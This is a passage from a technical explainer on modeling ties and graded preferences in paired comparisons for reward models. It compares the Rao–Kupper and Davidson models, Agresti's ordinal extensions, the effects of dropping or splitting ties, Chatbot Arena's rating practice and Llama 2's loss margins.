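The Elo system used in chess implicitly uses the same model. It counts a draw as half a win, and under the two-judgment model the expected score, P(A wins) plus half of P(tie), is σ(Δ/2), which is Elo's curve with a different scale. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) also finds that the model of draws implicit in Elo is Davidson's at this value of the tie parameter, up to a scale factor.

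### The two models side by side

Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 and Davidson with ν = 1 both give equally strong responses a 50% chance of tying, but their predictions diverge as the gap in strength grows.

| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 |
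| 2 | 0.711 | 0.246 | 0.043 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 |

The difference comes from the tie formulas. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability of a tie is ν² − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities. In Davidson's model, it is 2ν times the square root of that product, which shrinks much more slowly as the gap widens. At a gap of 6, where one response is about 400 times as strong as the other, the probability of a tie is still 9% under Davidson's model, compared with 0.7% under Rao–Kupper.

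But each model's scores are estimated separately, and a gap of 1 does not mean the same thing in both, so the table exaggerates how much their predictions would differ on real data. If Davidson's gaps are 1.5 times as large as Rao–Kupper's, Davidson's tie chances in the last two rows become 0.436 and 0.298, much closer to Rao–Kupper's 0.415 and 0.246. Bradley's 1982 review, *Paired Comparisons*, reported that the two models gave very similar results in applications and called the choice between them "a matter of intuitive appeal". It also noted Davidson's proof that the two models' tests for whether all items are equally good become equivalent in large samples.

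The difference in scale still matters when developers use the scores elsewhere. In RLHF, multiplying the score gaps by 1.5 has the same effect on the ideal language model as lowering the penalty strength β by a third. A developer who switches from one tie model to the other will probably need to tune β again.

### Choosing or estimating the tie parameter

One option is to set ν by assuming a probability p that raters would call two equally good responses a tie. Then ν is (1 + p) / (1 − p) for Rao–Kupper and p / (1 − p) for Davidson. Chen and colleagues, who built both models into DPO, used p = 0.5 as a convenient assumption rather than measuring it. This gives the values 3 and 1 in the table.

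Mixing pairs of identical responses into the raters' queue would give a rough estimate of p. The estimate would probably be too high, because identical texts are easier to recognise as equal than different answers that are equally good.

Alternatively, the developer can estimate ν from the ties in the data, along with the scores, by minimizing the same log loss as for Bradley–Terry but with three possible outcomes. Firth and colleagues note that in Davidson's model, the expected number of ties at the best fit equals the number that raters recorded. This still holds when a neural network supplies the scores, because the derivation varies only ν.

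If an optimizer moves ν below 1, the Rao–Kupper formula returns a negative probability for a tie. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) avoids this by writing ν as 1 + e^s and optimizing s, which can take any value. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which ranks language models by their wins and ties against one another, fits the strengths and the tie parameter together for both Rao–Kupper and Davidson. It subtracts the average log-strength from each language model's log-strength, since only the differences matter.

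Published values of ν are not always comparable. Firth and colleagues write Davidson's tie term as δ√(ab), without the 2, so their δ = 2 is the same model as ν = 1.

### More than two grades and a tie

Both models extend to graded labels such as "slightly better", which raters often give. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, worked out the extensions on data from an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They answered on a seven-point scale from strong preference for one ribbon, through no preference, to strong preference for the other. Of the 300 judgments, 43 were "no preference". Rao and Kupper had used the same experiment as their example, as had Davidson.

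#### Cumulative models

The cumulative model keeps Rao and Kupper's perceived difference but adds thresholds. The seven grades need six thresholds, in three pairs symmetric about zero, which Agresti estimated at ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. A perceived difference between −0.37 and 0.37 is "no preference", one between 0.37 and 0.83 is a mild preference, one between 0.83 and 2.40 is moderate, and anything beyond 2.40 is strong. With only three grades, there is one pair of thresholds and the model is the same as Rao–Kupper.

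These cut points show how the secretaries used the scale. For two ribbons of equal quality, the model predicts that they would report no preference 18% of the time, a mild preference for a given ribbon 10% of the time, and a moderate preference for it 22% of the time. They would therefore choose "moderate" about twice as often as "mild", even though the ribbons are equally good. The cut points measure how wide each grade is for a particular group of raters, which the labels alone don't show.

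The same model covers scales with no tie option. When the number of grades is even, the middle cut point is 0, so "slightly better" is a band on one side of 0. NVIDIA's signed scale from −3 to 3, which has no 0, would need five cut points, and Meta's scale, with four grades of preference in each direction, would need seven.

#### Adjacent-category models

The adjacent-category model compares the chances of neighbouring grades. Let m be the gap between two items on this model's own scale. For each step towards the better item, the odds of the next grade over the current one are e^m times a constant for that step. With three grades, the steps from "B wins" to "tie" and from "tie" to "A wins" both include the factor e^m, so A's chance of winning is e^(2m) times B's, and the chance of a tie is a constant times the geometric mean of the two. This is Davidson's model, with a reward gap of 2m and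 2ν as the constant.

With seven grades, a mild preference for A is e^(2m) times as likely as a mild preference for B. The factor is e^(4m) for moderate preferences and e^(6m) for strong ones. Agresti's estimates for the best and worst ribbons, numbers 3 and 4, give factors of 3.4, 11.5 and 38.9. On the logarithmic scale, where evidence adds, a strong preference therefore counts three times as much as a mild one.

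The table shows what the secretaries answered about those two ribbons, with the numbers that each model expects.

| Answer | Secretaries | Cumulative model | Adjacent-category model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for ribbon 3 | 12 | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Moderate preference for ribbon 3 | 13 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Mild preference for ribbon 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| No preference | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Mild preference for ribbon 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
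| Moderate preference for ribbon 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Strong preference for ribbon 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Across all ten pairs of ribbons, the cumulative and adjacent-category models fitted about equally well. Agresti's misfit statistic, which should be near 53 if a model is right, was 49.8 for the cumulative model and 48.2 for the adjacent-category model. With 300 judgments spread over 70 cells, this test would detect only large errors.

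The adjacent-category model assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. Agresti also estimated the spacing from the data, fixing "no preference" at 0 and "strong" at 3, and got 1.93 for "mild" and 2.32 for "moderate". By these estimates, most of the distance lies between no preference and a mild one, so whether a rater names a winner matters more than how strongly they prefer it. Estimating the spacing improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. Still, developers who score "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 make the same assumption, and they usually have enough data to test it.

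Agresti also warned about raters who judge several pairs, as preference raters nearly always do. These fits all treat judgments as independent, but one person's answers tend to be correlated. He had 53 graduate students each taste and compare all three pairs of Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi. Treating the answers as independent, he found evidence that the drinks differed, with a test statistic of 7.79 against the usual cut-off of 5.99. When he allowed for dependence within each student, the statistic fell to 3.41. The estimated differences between the drinks shrank, while their standard errors barely changed. Because there were so few students, Agresti concluded only that it may be unwise to assume independence without checking.

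### One tie parameter for everyone

Using a single ν assumes that equally good responses tie at the same rate for every rater and prompt, but raters differ. Suppose that half of them call a tie on 20% of equal pairs and the other half on 80%. Overall, they call a tie on 50%, so ν = 3 fits at a gap of 0. At a gap of 2, the first group would call a tie on 9% of pairs and the second on 53%, an average of 31%, but the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3 predicts 25%.

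The error for individual raters is more serious. A tie is good evidence that the responses are close if the rater rarely uses the tie button, but weak evidence if they use it constantly. With one ν for all raters, both ties affect the scores equally.

Prompts also differ in how likely they are to produce ties. Raters may have no reason to prefer one of two correct answers to a factual question, but they can almost always find some difference between two essays. The best evidence that tie rates vary with the material comes from Chatbot Arena. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to about 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. With one tie parameter, both models had errors above 10% on ties. The errors fell by two orders of magnitude when each pair of chatbots had its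 own tie parameter, built from contributions by the two chatbots.

Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the version the researchers used for their main ranking has 20 tie parameters for each chatbot, or 2,580 in all, to describe 3,455 pairs. The extra parameters barely changed the order of the chatbots, and the top places were stable whichever model the researchers used. A crude model of ties is enough for someone who only wants a ranking, but not for training a reward model, which adjusts the gap on every pair.

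A shared ν also misrepresents contested pairs. If four raters split two against two with strong preferences, the best-fitting gap is 0, where both models in the table make a tie the most likely answer. Under these models, the chance that all four raters would name a winner is one in 16. The absence of ties suggests that the raters were not indifferent, but the models can attribute it only to chance. Zhang and colleagues' model, with its range of scores, can represent the disagreement directly.

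### "Equal" and "unsure" in one outcome

Papers differ on what the threshold represents. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes it as a judge's inability to discriminate between two items, which is close to Rao and Kupper's own reasoning. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training language models on ties, describes it as uncertainty and noise in the strengths, which arise when human raters are inconsistent or a language model acts as judge. That doesn't fit the derivation, where the random error already represents noise. If raters became noisier and kept the same threshold, they would perceive more large differences and call fewer ties between equal responses.

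GPT-4 scored each response in Guo and colleagues' training data separately, and the researchers counted two responses with the same score as tied, so these ties do not come from anyone's perception either. In one such pair, both answers correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet, and one adds that it is 95% confident. The frequency of such ties depends partly on how finely GPT-4 scored, and a fitted ν would reflect that as well.

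The harder problem is that a rater who cannot judge the responses may click "tie" even when one is right and the other wrong. Under either model, a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal, so this label pulls the scores together, although it is no evidence that they should be close.

A separate "can't tell" outcome would need a different model from a tie. The simplest model gives it a probability that depends on the prompt and the rater but not on the reward gap. The label then has no effect on the scores, so the developer may as well leave the pair out, as Christiano and colleagues did with their "can't compare" answers. With a single tie button, or a grade such as Meta's "negligibly better / unsure", nobody can tell which labels should pull the scores together and which should have no effect.

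## What dropping, splitting or guessing ties does to the estimated gap

Most reward models are plain Bradley–Terry models, which have no outcome for a tie, so developers have to handle tied labels before training. They can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for each response, or make the rater name a winner. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which applies the model to algorithms tested on many datasets, calls dropping "forget" and half-wins "spread". It also lists a cruder rule, "add", which gives both sides a full win.

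The effect of each treatment depends on how the ties arise. Suppose that raters follow either Davidson's model with ν = 1 or Rao and Kupper's with ν = 3, so that half of all equal pairs tie. A developer then drops, splits or guesses the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to an unlimited number of labels. For a single pair of responses, the fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's wins, so we can calculate it from each model's outcome probabilities.

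| Treatment of ties | Davidson, true gap 1 | Davidson, true gap 2 | Rao–Kupper, true gap 1 | Rao–Kupper, true gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 2.80 |
| Half a win each, or a random winner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| A full win each | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

### Dropping the ties

If raters follow Davidson's model and the true gap is 1, 100 of them will give about 39 votes to A and 14 to B, and 47 will call a tie. Dropping the ties leaves A with e times as many votes as B, so the fitted gap is exactly 1. This holds at any gap and for any value of ν. A developer who drops ties therefore doesn't need to know how readily raters use the tie button, and the estimate isn't harmed even if some raters or prompts produce far more ties than others.

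Under Rao and Kupper's model, the same 100 raters would give about 48 votes to A and 11 to B. Without a tie option, they would have split 73 to 27. The threshold removes 35% of A's wins but 59% of B's, because a rater who picks the weaker response usually does so by a narrow difference, and narrow differences become ties. Dropping the ties then makes A look better than it is. This bias is a practical consequence of the model breaking Luce's choice axiom, which Chen and colleagues note.

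When the true gap is small, the fitted gap is too large by a factor of 1 + p, where p is the share of equal pairs that tie. With p = 0.5, a gap of 0.2 comes out at about 0.3. As the true gap grows, the excess approaches ln ν, which is 1.10 in this example.

### Half-wins and random winners

Counting a tie as half a win and tossing a coin to pick the winner give the same fitted gap, because a fair coin gives each response half of the ties on average. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, A's share of the votes becomes σ(Δ/2), so the fitted gap is half the true one whatever its size. This uniform rescaling matters little, because it doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, and in RLHF a developer can compensate by halving the penalty strength β.

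Under Davidson's model, counting ties as half-wins multiplies small gaps by 1 − p, where p is the tie rate for equally good responses. The gaps therefore shrink uniformly only if p is the same for all prompts. If raters call a tie on 20% of equal essays but 80% of equal factual answers, the fitted gaps are 0.8 times the true ones for essays and 0.2 times for factual answers. The reward model would then penalize factual errors too little relative to weak essays, and no single value of β can correct this.

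Under Rao and Kupper's model, counting ties as half-wins or dropping them also distorts the gaps in a way that rescaling can't fix. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. With half-wins, the fitted gap is 0.77 for each neighbouring pair, which implies 1.54 between A and C, but comparing A and C directly gives 1.61. A reward model gives each response one score, so it can't match all three gaps and its scores are a compromise. Dropping ties makes the neighbouring gaps add up to 2.94, which is more than the direct gap of 2.80. These discrepancies are about 5%, which is probably small compared with the other errors in a reward model.

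### The bias theorem of Liu, Ge and Zhu

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derived the size of this bias for ordinary preference datasets, which have no tie labels. They assume that raters follow Rao and Kupper's model but have to name a winner, and that raters choose at random on pairs they would have called a tie.

The argument has two steps. The log loss is lowest when the probability that the model gives to A equals the frequency with which raters name A. That frequency is P(A wins) + ½P(tie), so the fitted gap is the one at which a Bradley–Terry model gives this probability. Solving for it, with Δ as the true gap, gives

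fitted gap = Δ + ln[ (2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−Δ)) ].

The logarithm on the right is the bias. It has the opposite sign to Δ and shrinks the fitted gap, but never reverses the gap's sign. The bias remains even with unlimited data, and its absolute size stays below ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν). This limit is 0.22 at ν = 2, 0.51 at ν = 3, 0.96 at ν = 5 and 1.62 at ν = 10.

For near-ties, the proportion lost is more useful than the limit. At small gaps the fitted value is 1 − p² times the true one, a loss of 25% at ν = 3 and 44% at ν = 5. At ν = 5, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.58. To show that gaps of this size are typical, Liu and colleagues cite ten reward models that B. Wang, Zheng and others trained on Anthropic's public data. For 83.6% of the pairs, the average gap was between −0.6 and 2.94. But those are Bradley–Terry estimates too, so if the theorem applies, they are already smaller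 than the true gaps.

The limit on the bias depends on Rao and Kupper's model, in which ties become rare as the gap widens and the bias levels off. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the estimate is always half the true gap, so a gap of 6 is estimated as 3.

The theorem also assumes that raters choose at random when they have to break a tie. In Rao and Kupper's model, a rater calls a tie when the perceived difference is below the threshold, but that difference may still favour one side. If raters who have to choose follow it, A wins with probability σ(Δ), as in the plain Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted gap is unbiased.

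Labels on close pairs don't easily show whether raters who must pick a winner follow a faint impression or guess at random. At a true gap of 0.5 and ν = 3, a rater who followed a faint impression would pick the better response in about 56% of would-be ties, compared with 50% for a rater who guessed. Meta's helpfulness model matched 54.7% of the labels that raters had marked "negligibly better / unsure", which is compatible with either. A direct test would be to let raters click "tie", ask them to name a winner anyway, and count how often other raters agree with those choices.

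Raters may also break ties by a common rule, and then the bias can be much larger than the theorem allows. NVIDIA told its raters to prefer the shorter response if two were otherwise equal. Suppose raters would call half of all equal pairs ties but always pick the shorter response instead. The shorter response then wins 75% of the time, and the fitted gap between two equal responses is 1.10. Even a mild habit, such as picking the second response in 60% of ties, gives a gap of 0.20 between equal responses.

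### The proposed correction

Since the formula links every true gap to one fitted gap, a developer who knows ν can work back from the fitted gap to the true one. Liu and colleagues do this at each training step. They treat the model's current gap as the biased value, solve the formula for the true gap, calculate the bias and subtract it from the current gap inside the loss.

As described, this correction goes the wrong way. With a true gap of 1 and ν = 3, raters name A 68.3% of the time, and the loss is lowest when the number inside σ is 0.77. The bias is negative when A is ahead, so subtracting it makes the number inside σ larger than the model's gap, which then settles at 0.58. Adding the bias makes that number smaller than the gap, which then settles at 1, the true value. Liu and colleagues call their method a variant of DPO with an offset, which requires the winner to lead by more than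 usual. That description fits adding the bias, so their code may well use the correct sign.

They tested the correction with DPO on Anthropic's data, which has no ties, using two open language models from the Pythia family. They measured how often the smaller model, Pythia-160M, ranked held-out pairs the same way as the human labels.

| Tie parameter ν | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 0.533 |
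| 2 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.596 |

The gain of seven percentage points appears to have been measured on only 240 pairs, since all four accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240 to within rounding. In that case plain DPO ranked 128 pairs correctly and the best version 145, and each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. Plain DPO was also barely better than guessing, so it is a weak baseline.

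For the larger Pythia-2.8B, the researchers tried only ν = 5, the best value in the table, and had two language models compare the corrected model's answers with those of plain DPO. Llama 3 70B chose the corrected model's answers 55.8% of the time and Qwen2 72B 53.7%. These percentages exclude ties and refusals. The researchers don't report how many comparisons remained, so it is hard to judge how much chance contributed.

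Part of the gain may also come from a change in the effective β rather than from modelling ties. For small gaps at ν = 5, adding the bias to the loss acts like multiplying β by 0.56 in plain DPO, and subtracting it acts like multiplying β by 1.8. Every experiment used β = 0.1. Running plain DPO with several values of β would show whether the tie model matters or whether 0.1 was a poor choice for these models.

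Their cleanest test is a simulation with known true rewards. They generated labels from Rao and Kupper's model and trained two copies of the same network, one on the tie labels with a tie-aware loss and the other on ties replaced by random winners with the Bradley–Terry loss. The tie-aware network's gaps were closer to the true gaps, and its advantage grew from 0.021 at ν = 2 to 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10. The direction agrees with the theorem, but the differences are tiny compared with the theorem's limits, perhaps only because the true gaps were small.

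### How much information each treatment loses

A way of handling ties can give an unbiased estimate of the gap and still lose information. Fisher information measures how much precision each label adds. With n labels, the variance of the best estimate is about 1/(nI), where I is the information per label, so a method that loses half the information needs twice as many labels to reach the same precision.

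The table gives the share of information lost compared with keeping the ties and fitting the correct model. The figures apply when the developer knows ν and uses it to convert a biased gap back to the true one.

| True gap | Davidson (ν = 1): drop | Random winner | Soft label of 0.5 | Rao–Kupper (ν = 3): drop | Random winner | Soft label of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
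| 1 | 11% | 50% | 0% | 35% | 49% | 2% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 0% | 70% | 47% | 5% |

The Davidson columns come from treating that model as two independent judgments, each made at half the gap Δ, with a tie when they disagree. Let q = σ(Δ/2) be the chance that one judgment favours A. The two judgments together give information q(1 − q)/2 about the gap. Picking a random winner for each tie is equivalent to keeping only one of the two judgments, so it always loses exactly half the information.

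A soft label keeps both judgments, because its target of 1, 0.5 or 0 is the share of them that favoured A. Davidson's log loss equals twice the soft-label loss at half the score gap, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. The developer therefore loses nothing by using soft labels, but the scores are on half of Davidson's scale.

If the developer drops the ties, a share 1 − 2q(1 − q) of the labels remains, and each carries the usual Bradley–Terry information, σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). At a gap of 0, the information per original label is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, the same as for the full data. At a gap of 1 it is 0.104, compared with 0.118 for the full data, and at a gap of 2 it is 0.064, compared with 0.098.

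Ties help estimate the gap between two responses only when the responses are unequal. The chance of a tie is highest at a gap of 0 and hardly changes nearby. It is 50% at a gap of 0 and 49.97% at a gap of 0.1, a difference too small to detect with any realistic number of ties. At larger gaps the chance falls noticeably, so if comparisons with other responses have already established that A is better than B, a tie between them is evidence that A isn't better by much. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, a tie is 2.2 times as likely at a gap of 1 as at a gap of 4. Under Rao and Kupper's model, ties become rare faster as the gap widens, so a tie between unequal responses is stronger evidence and dropping it loses more information.

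Developers can most safely discard ties between responses that really are equal. Discarding a tie does more harm when the rater missed or dismissed a real difference, but the tie label alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Forced choice takes more labels than it seems to, because guesses on ties pull the win rate toward an even split. Telling a gap of 0.2 from an even split takes about 400 ordinary Bradley–Terry labels. If raters follow Davidson's model with ν = 1, it takes about 800 judgments with a tie button, and the rater picks a winner in about 400 of them. Without a tie button, it takes about 1,600 if raters guess when they would have called a tie.

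This result again depends mainly on the assumption that raters guess. Under Rao and Kupper's model, raters who follow a faint impression when they have to choose would provide 0.25 units of information per label at a gap of 0, compared with 0.281 if they could call a tie. Forcing a choice would then lose only 11% of the information, rather than the 50% lost when raters guess at random. The loss would rise to 28% at a gap of 1 and 50% at a gap of 2, because a forced label doesn't record that the rater found the pair close.

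### When the tie parameter is unknown

How much we can learn about the gap from ties depends on whether ν is known. With a single pair and an unknown ν, the ties in Davidson's model only help estimate ν, which was H. A. David's objection to the model. In that case, dropping the ties loses no information about the gap, however wide it is.

When many pairs share one ν, the total number of ties determines ν, and the ties on each pair then help to estimate its gap. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* adds the condition that, at the best-fitting scores, each item's expected points must equal its recorded points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Davidson's own fit therefore also counts a tie as half a point, but unlike the half-win treatment, it calculates expected points from probabilities that allow for ties.

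*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if every item meets every other equally often, the fitted Davidson model ranks items in the same order as a points system with two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. In that case, someone who wants only a ranking can count points and ignore the tie parameter ν.

A wrong value of ν is more harmful. A developer who assumes ν = 1 might train on soft labels and double the scores afterwards. If the real tie rate for equal pairs is 20%, small gaps will come out 60% too large, and if it is 80%, they will come out 60% too small. Dropping the ties avoids this risk under Davidson's model but not under Rao and Kupper's, where dropping them overstates the gap by an amount that depends on ν.

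A model with a tie outcome does not necessarily fit better, either. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* compared Davidson's model with the simpler treatments and found it significantly worse on two measures of fit, which the paper calls unexpected. This may be because the study counted practically equivalent results as ties, a rule that resembles Rao and Kupper's threshold more than Davidson's geometric mean. The measures of fit may also not be comparable, because the simpler treatments turn ties into wins or remove them before fitting, while Davidson's model has to predict them.

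### Chatbot Arena's ratings

The best-known use of half-wins is Chatbot Arena, whose original code counted every tie as half a win for each model. Programmers usually do this by entering a tie twice, as a win and as a loss, each with half the weight, as in *elo calculation*, a script for a separate arena. The result is the same as a soft label of 0.5.

Counting each tie as half a win changes what a leaderboard lead means. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, which includes half of the ties. If a third of votes between equal models are ties and voters follow Davidson's model, the leading model would win about 70% of the votes that name a winner. Anyone who reads the 64% as the win rate among those votes underestimates the lead.

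Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether ties belong in such ratings. They used three sets of Arena votes, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons, of which roughly 30–40% were ties. For each of four rating systems, including Elo and an online version of Bradley–Terry, they went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They compared updating on every vote with skipping the update after a tie.

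Skipping ties improved the predictions, even though the researchers still scored predictions on tied votes. Average accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. For Bradley–Terry the average gain was 1.1%, and on the votes for search-equipped models accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from having fewer updates.

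One reason may be that the rule they tested gives ties a lot of weight. In their account of the Arena method, a tie triggers both a win update and a loss update. If a vote with a winner triggers one update, this rule pulls the ratings together twice as strongly as counting the tie as half a win would, and it matches the "add" rule, which gives the smallest gaps in the first table. The gains are largest for plain Elo and smaller, at 0.7% and 0.5%, for the two systems that track uncertainty about each rating.

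They also found that a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The chance of a tie was almost the same whether the models' ratings were close or far apart, except in the most unequal tenth of pairings, where ties were 4–11% less likely. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective.

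This is evidence against a single ν shared by all prompts, and it weakens the case for pulling two chatbots' ratings together after a tie. It is weaker evidence about reward models, which score individual responses. Two chatbots with identical ratings can give one good and one bad answer to the same question, and two chatbots with very different ratings can both name the capital of France. A tie on that question is correct for the two responses but misleading about the difference between the chatbots.

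The site, now called Arena, still uses a Bradley–Terry model. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, all its leaderboards are based on an open-source package, which has an extension to account for features such as writing style. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, confirms that the package produces the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the company began to weight each vote by how rarely its pairing occurs, and to calculate confidence intervals from a formula instead of by resampling. Up to late October 2026 it lists no change to the treatment of ties, so the half-win rule is probably still in use, although Arena's published descriptions of the new package don't explain how it counts ties.

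Since May 2026, the ratings have also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into comparisons between two models. Users can pick a response or skip the vote, and Arena discards the skipped votes, so every vote it keeps has a winner. Arena found that these users favoured the response on the left, and added a term to the model to account for this. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the classical version of this correction, from Davidson and Beaver in 1977, which multiplies the strength of the first item by a constant and leaves the tie term unchanged.

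Correcting for position doesn't make the two kinds of vote comparable. If voters follow Davidson's model and skip when they see no difference, the new votes estimate the full gap between two models, while the older votes, with ties counted as half-wins, estimate a smaller one. If equally strong models tie a third of the time, a true gap of 0.87 would be estimated as 0.87 from the new votes and 0.58 from the old. A model's estimated lead would then depend partly on which kind of vote it had received more often. Users may also skip for other reasons, such as not wanting to read two long answers, and those skips are not ties.

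## Putting the strength of a preference into the training loss

Raters who must choose a winner often also record how much better it is, with labels such as "slightly better". According to Lambert, developers usually discard these grades before training and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert adds that using the grades has improved some models but has not become standard. Without the grades, the Bradley–Terry loss treats slight and strong preferences alike.

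Developers who keep the grades have four main ways to use them. They can subtract a loss margin from the reward gap, multiply the loss by a weight, replace the named winner with a soft label, or train the model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons.

### One slight and one strong preference under four losses

Suppose raters called the winner "slightly better" in one pair and "significantly better" in another, and the reward model currently gives both pairs the same gap Δ.

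With a margin m, the loss is −log σ(Δ − m). Touvron and colleagues used this loss for Llama 2, with an m that depends on the grade. In one version, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure".

Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight w, giving −w log σ(Δ), and call this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. They set w to 1, 2 and 3 for NVIDIA's grades "slightly better", "better" and "much better".

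*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests soft labels with a target of 0.75 for "slightly better" and 1 for "better". A target of 1 is the same one an ordinary named winner gets.

Ratings regression trains the model to predict each response's rating, using squared error as the loss. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, the slight pair might have ratings of 3 and 2 and the strong pair 4 and 1. These values are typical, since Wang and colleagues found a difference of one in the helpfulness ratings for 58% of slight preferences, and a difference of three or four for 93.4% of the strongest preferences. The two squared errors add up to a term that depends on the sum of the scores plus ½(Δ − d)², where d is the difference in ratings, so the gradient with respect to the gap Δ is Δ − d.

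The table shows the gradients for both pairs. Training widens the gap when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive.

| Loss | Slight pair, gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Strong pair, gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −0.500 | −0.269 | −0.047 | −0.500 | −0.269 | −0.047 |
| Loss margin (1 and 3) | −0.731 | −0.500 | −0.119 | −0.953 | −0.881 | −0.500 |
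| Weight (1 and 3) | −0.500 | −0.269 | −0.047 | −1.500 | −0.807 | −0.142 |
| Soft label (0.75 and 1) | −0.250 | −0.019 | +0.203 | −0.500 | −0.269 | −0.047 |
| Ratings regression (d = 1 and 3) | −1.000 | 0 | +2.000 | −3.000 | −2.000 | 0 |

The loss margin requires less separation for the slight pair than for the strong one, but it still pushes the slight pair apart harder than the plain loss does. Only pairs in the bottom grade, where m is 0, get the plain loss, so the grades never weaken the push on a near-tie. The push also never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing apart a pair that a rater graded "slightly better" by mistake, as it would under the plain loss.

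The weight leaves the slight pair's gradient unchanged and triples the strong pair's, so the near-tie loses influence only relative to other pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, slight preferences make up 43% of the training pairs, but with weights of 1, 2 and 3 they carry between 20% and 27% of the total weight, depending on how the remaining pairs are split between the two stronger grades.

A soft label of 0.75 gives a pair with a slight preference a finite target, since the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.10, and training on the pair shrinks any larger gap. Regression on the difference in ratings also sets a finite target, and its gradient grows as the score gap moves further from that difference. If both responses have the same rating, the target is 0, even if most raters would prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

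Regression is also the only one of the four losses that sets the absolute level of the scores. It trains the model to score two useless answers near 0 and two excellent answers near 4, whereas every loss based on a comparison treats the two ties alike.

### Llama 2's loss margins

Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, trained with no loss margin, with the large margins given above, and with small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The table shows how often each version ranked held-out pairs the same way as the human label.

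| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margins | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margins | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margins produced the biggest gain, 1.6 percentage points, on the clearest pairs. On near-ties in the bottom grade, the small margins gained 0.5 points and the large ones lost 0.2 points. Touvron and colleagues conclude that a larger margin helps with pairs that are easy to separate and hurts with similar ones.

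The evidence that loss margins reduce accuracy on near-ties is weak. Meta held out 1,000 examples from each of 14 weekly batches. If all of these had been helpfulness pairs in the bottom grade, an accuracy near 54% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Fewer were, so the actual standard error is larger. The comparison is somewhat more precise because all three versions were tested on the same pairs, but a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. The table does support the weaker conclusion that loss margins gave almost no benefit on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues accept this because they think accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

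The margins had a larger effect on the scores themselves. Training with a margin made the model's scores more extreme and split them into two groups, more clearly so with the large margins. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift, and suggest more work on calibrating the scores.

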